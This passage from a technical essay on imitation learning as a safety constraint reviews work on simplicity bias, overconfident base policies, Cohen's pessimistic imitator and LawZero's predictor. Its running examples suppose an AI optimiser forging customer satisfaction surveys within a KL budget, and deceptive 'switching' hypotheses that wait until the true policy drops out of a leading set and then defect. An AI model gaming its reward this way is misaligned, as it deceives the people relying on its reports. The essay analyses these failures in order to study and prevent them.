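Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured how small networks generalise on rules that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible rules. Mingard and colleagues first set the networks' weights at random, 100 million times, and recorded which rule each setting produced. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones, with a rule's frequency falling roughly as 2^-K, where K is an estimate of its description length based on how well its 128 answers compress.

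Random networks' preference for simple rules resembles the universal prior, although nobody designed it in. The probability of any particular rule falls roughly as 2^-K, where K is its description length, but the number of rules of that length grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to produce a simple rule as a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 18 billion billion rules fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple. When the experimenters weakened the networks' bias toward simplicity by starting with larger random weights, the networks did worse on simple rules. This makes it much more likely that the bias caused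 the good results.

The networks with the stronger preference usually learned a rule simpler than the true one. An assistant that asks a customer with a burning router for an order number would make the same mistake.

The same pattern appeared with standard sets of small images, but those networks were too large for a full Bayesian calculation. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from other preferences that arise during training. Their results therefore support the idea that networks favour simple rules, but don't show how a language model would rank silence, copying and planning. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that a preference for simple rules probably helps with structured data but hurts with data closer to random.

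### Each network is a single draw

Mingard and colleagues also compared gradient descent with Bayes' rule. As the prior, they used how often random weights produced rules of each complexity, and they combined this with how well those rules fitted the training data. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points, and the complexities of the rules these networks learned closely matched the Bayesian prediction. According to them, the 2020 work had also found, for many kinds of data and network, that gradient descent finds each rule with a probability roughly equal to its posterior weight.

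The Bayesian probabilities here describe many training runs, and each run produces one network with one rule, so this evidence does not settle the question in favour of the theory.

In the earlier example with two surviving hypotheses, the ideal imitator gave forgery a credence of 1 in 1,025 after a fire report, so forging carried a penalty of 6.9 nats. If gradient descent instead picks one of the two hypotheses with the same odds, 1,024 out of every 1,025 companies will get a network that never forges surveys. The other company will get one that forges them after every fire report, and an optimiser there would face no penalty for forging.

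On this picture, most networks would not keep the small credence that the theorem requires, even if gradient descent followed Bayes' rule perfectly. Real language models probably fall between this picture and the full Bayesian average, since one network can average over the kinds of demonstrator in its training data. Engineers can partly restore the full average by training an *ensemble*, a set of networks whose predictions are averaged. But an ensemble of ten would have only about a 1% chance of including a hypothesis with weight 1/1,025.

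### Weights that the data leave undetermined

A small example shows how a network can end up with different behaviour after a fire, although all its training data are about other things. Let x be 1 if the customer's message reports a fire and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's credence in the reply "leave it on" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(b + wx))),

where b and w are weights. Training on ordinary chats sets b to −7, which gives the reply a credence of 1 in 1,098. The weight w has no effect on these chats because x is always 0. For each chat, gradient descent changes w in proportion to the prediction error times x, which is zero, so w keeps its random starting value.

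An ideal Bayesian has no evidence about w either, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose the prior gives w = 10 a probability of 1% and w = 0 a probability of 99%. After a fire report, the reply "leave it on" has a probability of 95% if w is 10 and 1 in 1,098 if w is 0. The ideal Bayesian averages the two, weighted by the prior, and gets about 1 in 96. If networks' starting values of w follow the same odds, one trained network in a hundred will give the reply 95%, and the others will give it 1 in 1,098 because they treat the fire report like any other message.

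*Weight decay*, a common training setting, reduces the network's uncertainty further. It shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so a weight the data never affect drifts towards zero. Every network then gives "leave it on" a credence of 1 in 1,098. This is safer than the Bayesian average in the example, because a low credence in that reply happens to be correct. It would be less safe if the ordinary reply were dangerous in a fire.

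Statisticians call a change in the inputs between training and use *covariate shift*. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes how averaging over weights can do harm in such cases. "Fire" appears in so many other texts in a large language model's training data that the weights connected with it are unlikely to stay at their starting values. The undetermined parts would be less obvious combinations of features, which are harder to find and test.

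### Overconfidence in robot control

The clearest evidence that trained networks lack Bayesian caution comes from robotics. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to copy expert demonstrations and then used those networks as base policies for reinforcement learning. In one task, a simulated five-fingered hand had to unlatch a door and pull it open. The imitator learned from 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each.

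A robot's actions are continuous quantities, so the network outputs a bell curve for each movement. The centre of the curve is the predicted action, and its width shows how uncertain the prediction is. An ideal Bayesian's curve should widen in positions unlike any in the demonstrations, but the network's curve became extremely narrow there. A Gaussian process trained on the same data produced curves that were narrow near the demonstrations and wide elsewhere, as expected of a model that returns to its prior away from the data.

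A narrow curve has a dramatic effect on the KL penalty. If the new policy and the base policy have equally wide curves with centres a distance D apart, the divergence is

D² / 2σ²,

where σ is the width, measured as a standard deviation. For a distance of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 nats if σ is 0.5, 12.5 nats if σ is 0.1, and 1,250 nats if σ is 0.01. A bell curve is never exactly zero, but the last figure is far beyond any budget considered so far.

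Rudner and colleagues showed that the narrow widths caused the failures. They gave several base policies the same predicted actions and changed only the widths. On their own, those actions opened the door about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's widths, the optimiser learned to succeed nearly every time. With widths from neural networks, it succeeded at most about 20% of the time and then got worse. Setting a minimum width didn't fix the problem on this task, and neither did ensembles or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to get varied predictions. But on a simulated running task with 15 longer demonstrations, ensembles and dropout did nearly as well as the Gaussian process.

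When the base policy is an overconfident network, the penalty keeps the optimiser very close to the network's predictions, even in an unfamiliar situation where they may be wrong. Rudner and colleagues found that optimisers tied to overconfident networks had to copy poor actions in situations far from the demonstrations. If the router company's assistant were almost certain that the worker would tell a customer to leave a burning router on, that reply would carry almost no penalty, while the worker's real reply would carry a very large one.

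These results count against any general claim that learned imitators stay uncertain in new situations. They may apply less to language models, which don't have to center their probability on a single prediction and which learn from far more than 25 demonstrations. LeBrun and colleagues found that language models spread probability too widely, although they tested garbled versions of familiar sentences rather than new situations.

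### A more direct test

Researchers could adapt LeBrun and colleagues' method to test the theory in language models. They could again use a language model as the demonstrator, sample many support chats from it, and remove every chat that mentions a fire. They would then train several networks on the remaining chats and show each one a fire report.

Because the demonstrator is a model, researchers could compare the probabilities it assigns to silence, repetition and one fixed, complicated reply with the networks' credences in them. If the networks overestimated the probability of the simple replies by much more than that of the complicated one, that would support the claim about description length. Training several networks would show whether each one kept some credence in these replies or the networks just differed from each other. Repeating the test with more chats, still without any fires,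 would show whether more data about ordinary situations reduced the credence.

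## Can an imitator be built that withholds probability when it is unsure?

An ordinary Bayesian imitator has to divide all its probability among the possible actions, even when its hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes a *pessimistic imitator* that can leave some probability unassigned and ask the worker instead. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses, so an action gets zero probability if even one of them assigns it zero.

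The rule adapts an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper seeks rewards, but it is pessimistic about what it doesn't know and can let a mentor decide instead.

### Choosing the leading hypotheses

The imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. The hypothesis in place n belongs to the leading set if

w_n ≥ α (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n),

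where α is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. A smaller α lets more hypotheses in, but never more than 1/α of them, because the hypothesis in place n has at most 1/n of the total weight of the first n.

For each action, the imitator then takes the minimum probability across the leading set. These minimums add up to less than one whenever the leading hypotheses disagree, and the imitator asks the human with whatever probability is left. In the refund example, the strict, lenient and cautious hypotheses had posterior weights of 0.667, 0.300 and 0.033:

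| | Refuse | Offer credit | Pass to manager | Ask the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 0.667 | 0.317 | 0.017 | – |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When α is 0.05, the cautious hypothesis has too little weight to be included in the set. Lowering α to 0.01 brings it in, which reduces the probability of offering credit. At either value, the pessimistic imitator never passes a request to a manager on its own, but if the worker would do so, the imitator can still find out by asking.

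### A fire report with two hypotheses left

Suppose, as before, that only the worker's true policy μ and a switching hypothesis μ′ with 1/1,024 of μ's weight are left. After a fire report, μ assigns probability 0.9 to telling the customer to unplug the router and 0.1 to asking for the order number. The switching hypothesis assigns probability 0.6 to forging the satisfaction survey and divides the remaining 0.4 between the other two actions in the same ratio as μ.

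The ordinary mixture assigns forgery a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so an optimiser can make forgery certain while diverging from the mixture by 7.4 nats. The pessimistic imitator with α = 0.0001 has both hypotheses in its leading set. It assigns 0.36 to "unplug", 0.04 to the order number and zero to forgery, and it asks the worker with the remaining probability of 0.6.

Each time the worker answers a fire report without forging anything, μ′ loses 60% of its weight relative to μ. Three such answers reduce that weight from 0.00098 to 0.00006, below the threshold. The imitator then handles fire reports exactly as the worker would, without asking. But a hypothesis that switches after a flood has lost no weight, so the imitator may have to ask again when the first flood comes.

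Setting α too large can be worse than having no safeguard. If the weights were reversed and α were 0.01, the true policy would drop out of the leading set. The imitator would then forge the survey 60% of the time after a fire report and never ask anyone.

### Keeping the true policy in the set

The guarantees require the true policy to be among the hypotheses with a prior weight w(μ) above zero. If so, the chance that it ever leaves the leading set is at most α/w(μ). To keep this chance below some small number δ, the engineers need

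α < δ w(μ).

This is because 1/w(μ|h), the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight, does not rise on average when the replies come from the worker, though an unlucky run of replies can raise it. If it starts at 1,000, the chance that it ever reaches 100,000 is therefore at most 1 in 100. As long as it stays below 100,000, the true policy's weight is above 0.00001, which is enough for the leading set if α is 0.00001.

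In the comments on Michael Cohen's 2021 forum post, Hubinger worried that deceptive hypotheses might all match the human's actions until they had pushed the true policy out of the set, and then turn deceptive at the same time. Cohen answered that this can't happen if α is low enough. The bound concerns only the true policy's weight, so it holds even if the false hypotheses all agree.

As long as the true policy is in the set, the minimum for any action is at most the probability that policy gives it. So the imitator is never more likely to pick an action itself than the worker is to take it. The convergence bound for ordinary imitators, by contrast, kept the imitator from giving too little probability to the worker's own actions.

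An action can be more likely overall than it is for the worker, because the worker also chooses actions when the imitator asks. Suppose the worker really follows the lenient policy and refuses 40% of late requests. With α at 0.01, the imitator refuses 40% of the time by itself and asks 50% of the time. The worker refuses in 40% of those cases, which adds 20%, for a total of 60%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it is for the worker, so an action the worker never takes still has a probability of zero.

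### How quickly the questions become rare

An imitator that always asked would satisfy all of this and be useless. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* therefore also proves that the asking probabilities shrink. If |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of their cubes over all time is at most

|A| α^-3 (24/w(μ) + 12).

The cube appears because the imitator learns only from the worker's answers, which it sees only when it asks. If it saw every answer, the sum of the squared disagreements would be finite. Having to ask contributes another factor of θ.

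The imitator can ask infinitely many questions even if the cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite sum. If the asking probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also proves that a sufficiently unlikely event under the worker stays unlikely under the imitator, provided the outside world responds to their actions in the same way. But the bound is very loose. With five possible actions, w(μ) = 0.5, α = 0.01 and a history of 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events whose probability under the worker is below roughly 10^-29,000, so the guarantee is far more convincing for things the worker would never do than for rare ones.

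### Half a million hypotheses about restaurants

The only experiment in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* is a small simulation of a travel agency. A human recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each hypothesis assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to each feature for each client. With 12 such probabilities to assign, there are 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's real tastes.

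With α = 10^-14, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 2^15 (32,768) steps, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked a question on roughly 4% of requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the true hypothesis gave one combination of features a probability of 0.222. Others in the leading set gave it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.111.

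This is much better than the theorem guarantees. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed asking probabilities to about 2 × 10^50. The actual sum can't have been much above 487, since the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability.

However, the simulation leaves out the hard part of the problem, because one of its hypotheses is exactly right and none of them switches to new behaviour after an event. The simulation shows that the imitator can learn familiar tastes without asking too often, but not how often it would ask in a world full of new situations.

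### A KL budget from the pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as a base policy for reinforcement learning. Write ν_α for its probabilities. While the true policy is in the leading set, ν_α(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a, so for any new policy π

ln( π(a) / ν_α(a) ) ≥ ln( π(a) / μ(a) ).

Averaging over the actions π takes gives

KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

Any policy within 20 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 20 nats of the worker. If the worker would never forge a survey, the penalty for forging one is infinite, as it would be if the engineers could measure divergence from the worker directly. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

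This depends on updating the weights only on the worker's own actions, because the optimiser's actions could otherwise push the true policy out of the set.

Even a budget as strict as one measured from the worker permits some bad behaviour. If the worker has a one-in-a-million chance of insulting a customer, making the insult certain uses 13.8 nats of a budget measured from the worker, and a 20-nat budget measured from the pessimistic imitator may allow it. The proposal removes only the extra danger that comes from using an imitation.

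The budget can also be too tight. Suppose the worker follows the strict refund policy, and the pessimistic imitator with α = 0.01 assigns probability 0.4 to refusing and 0.1 to offering credit. Both are half the worker's probabilities, so an optimiser that behaved exactly like the worker would use 0.69 nats on each late request. It would run out of a 20-nat budget after 28 requests if the disagreement lasted that long.

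In an extreme case, each action is ruled out by at least one of the leading hypotheses, so every policy has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the optimiser decline to act. Scoring unfinished histories as zero would give it a reason to continue whenever its budget allows. They would prefer it to ask a human whenever it doesn't choose an action itself.

### How many questions could it need?

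In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano described a difficult case with N equally weighted hypotheses about the human, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the correct action. The imitator cannot tell whether the lone dissenting hypothesis is the correct one, so it has to ask the human about every decision. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the weight on the correct hypothesis, and Christiano thought w(μ) was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a real person.

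Ordinary Bayesian prediction has an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(μ). With a million equally likely hypotheses, that bound is about 20 bits, while a bound of 1/w(μ) questions would be a million. The theorem's bound grows faster still, at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(μ), because α has to be below w(μ).

Cohen accepted the case but thought it unrealistic for the whole learning process. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth will probably have predicted something else. As long as this continues, each observation eliminates a large share of them. The problem arises when the remaining hypotheses all predict the human well and differ only at isolated moments.

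The engineers can shorten the early phase by recording the human for a while before the imitator acts, then using the posterior weights as the new prior. This lets them choose a larger α. The recording helps little with switching hypotheses, which lose no weight during it.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that would need fewer questions. It assumes two possible actions and hypotheses that involve no chance. It also assumes that the engineers know an upper limit m on the total weight of the malign hypotheses and a lower limit w on the weight of the true one. At each decision, the algorithm adds up the weight behind each action:

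- If one action leads by more than m, or the other has no support, take the leading action.
- Otherwise, ask the human.

A lead larger than m can't be due to the malign hypotheses alone. When the algorithm asks a question, the two sides have nearly equal weight, so the answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/m) questions, the remaining weight is comparable to m. Each later question eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of w or more, so this stage takes about m/w questions. If w is one in a billion and m is one in a million, the total is around 1,020 questions, compared with a billion in Christiano's case.

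Christiano agreed that this worked for a human who never acts at random. For a human who sometimes does, he expected the number to grow with the square of m/w, to about a million in this example, because a malign hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly at many decisions. He and Cohen disagreed about this ratio, and if it were 2^100, neither version would be usable.

Kosoy also pointed out that the sketch allows actions that are dangerous in combination, even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. The pessimistic imitator does not have this weakness while the true policy is in its set, because it can only pick actions that the human might take after the same history.

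Asking also has to be safe. A support assistant can keep a customer waiting for a minute, but a car on a motorway may not be able to stop for advice. Christiano worried that many cautious systems might stop at once. For example, a regional power cut could be new to a thousand copies of the router assistant, which would all need the same worker at the same moment.

### Approximations

The pessimistic imitator is incomputable with the universal prior. Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time makes it computable, but leaves far too many programs to check. The engineers would also need to estimate w(μ), and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives no general method for doing so. It acknowledges that in many settings no hypothesis will match the human exactly, and does not settle whether a close match would be enough.

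For this reason, Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments with the pessimistic imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of trained networks might stand in for the leading set. But where a catastrophe was possible, they would not rely on such an ensemble without a strong argument that it covered all the relevant hypotheses.

Taking the minimum across an ensemble helps when the networks disagree. In the earlier example, 1,024 of every 1,025 trained networks never forged surveys, so ten networks would almost certainly include one that gave forgery a negligible probability. But if all ten make the same mistake, such as asking a customer with a burning router for an order number, the imitator sends that reply without asking the worker.

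Wording would also be a practical problem for a language model. Two networks may both give high probability to telling the customer to unplug the router, but divide it differently among possible phrasings. If the minimums add up to 0.99 at each token, the chance of completing a 200-token reply without a question is only 13%. An approximation would probably have to compare the meanings of whole replies.

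Researchers have tried simpler versions in robotics and driving. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* cites a 2019 system by Menda and others that hands control to the demonstrator when the models in an ensemble disagree, which made it more robust. A 2021 system by Hoque and others keeps requesting human input until its estimated error is well below the level that triggered the first request, to interrupt the human less often. These experiments used tasks that could be restarted after a mistake.

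*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that measures how similar its situation is to earlier ones and asks a mentor when it is too unfamiliar. This method doesn't use posterior weights. The paper proves that the share of steps on which the agent asks and the average reward it loses compared with the mentor both tend to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice.

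Progress can be slow when situations differ in many ways. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total loss over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, the bound on the average loss after a million steps is about 3% when n is 1 and 53% when n is 10. Like the Gaussian process, the method needs a good measure of similarity, or the agent won't recognise a new situation and ask for help.

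### Useful actions that no human would take

A pessimistic imitator blocks good ideas as readily as bad ones. If the best fix for a router fault is a sequence of commands that no support worker would ever send, the KL penalty for sending it is infinite. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and say their approach leads to decently superhuman performance but not the best possible.

An optimiser can still improve on the worker within the limit. Suppose it could always find a reply among the best thousandth of those the worker might send. By the ln(1/p) formula, its divergence from the worker would be 6.9 nats per reply, and more if the leading hypotheses disagreed. An assistant that gave every customer the worker's best answer in a thousand would be much better than the worker, but it could not discover a repair that the worker would never have tried.

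### LawZero's predictor

Another approach keeps the full Bayesian average but uses it to estimate harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues including Michael Cohen set out a design for a predictor that estimates whether statements about the world are true. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio's team belongs to, announced the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and describes it as a formal safety case.

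The design separates what people say from what is true. "The worker wrote that the router was safe" goes into the training data as a fact about the worker, while "the router was safe" is a separate statement with its own probability. Before the system acts or releases an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted risk of a specified harm with the risk of doing nothing. If the log-odds of harm are higher by more than a threshold, the system withholds the action or answer. (Bengio and colleagues call this threshold α too, but it has nothing to do with the leading set.)

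A small credence can help an optimiser stay within a KL budget, but it makes LawZero's system more cautious. Suppose the system's predictor gives a credence of 1 in 1,025 to a hypothesis on which a reply causes a fire, and the risk of fire is one in a million if the system stays silent. Sending the reply then raises the log-odds of a fire by about 6.9, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5 would block it, but one with a threshold of 10 would not. The pessimistic imitator, by contrast, needs only one leading hypothesis to rule out an action.

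Bengio and colleagues define caution as avoiding more confidence than the true posterior supports. For example, the predictor should not assign a probability of 96% when the posterior is 85%. They prove that such errors become rare if training brings the predictor close to the posterior for most of the questions people ask. They acknowledge that it may remain overconfident on rare questions, and a first fire report could be one.

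Their main safety theorem concerns predictors that would cause harm through many coordinated errors. It limits the chance that training produces one to the largest share of such predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. If the largest share were one in a trillion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, partly because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The theorem does not cover harm from a single honest mistake or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

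Bengio and colleagues argue that a good approximation of their training target retains the information needed to predict text, so in principle the predictor could also estimate what the worker would write next. If an engineer used those estimates as a base policy, the original problem would return, because the full posterior still gives weight to switching hypotheses.
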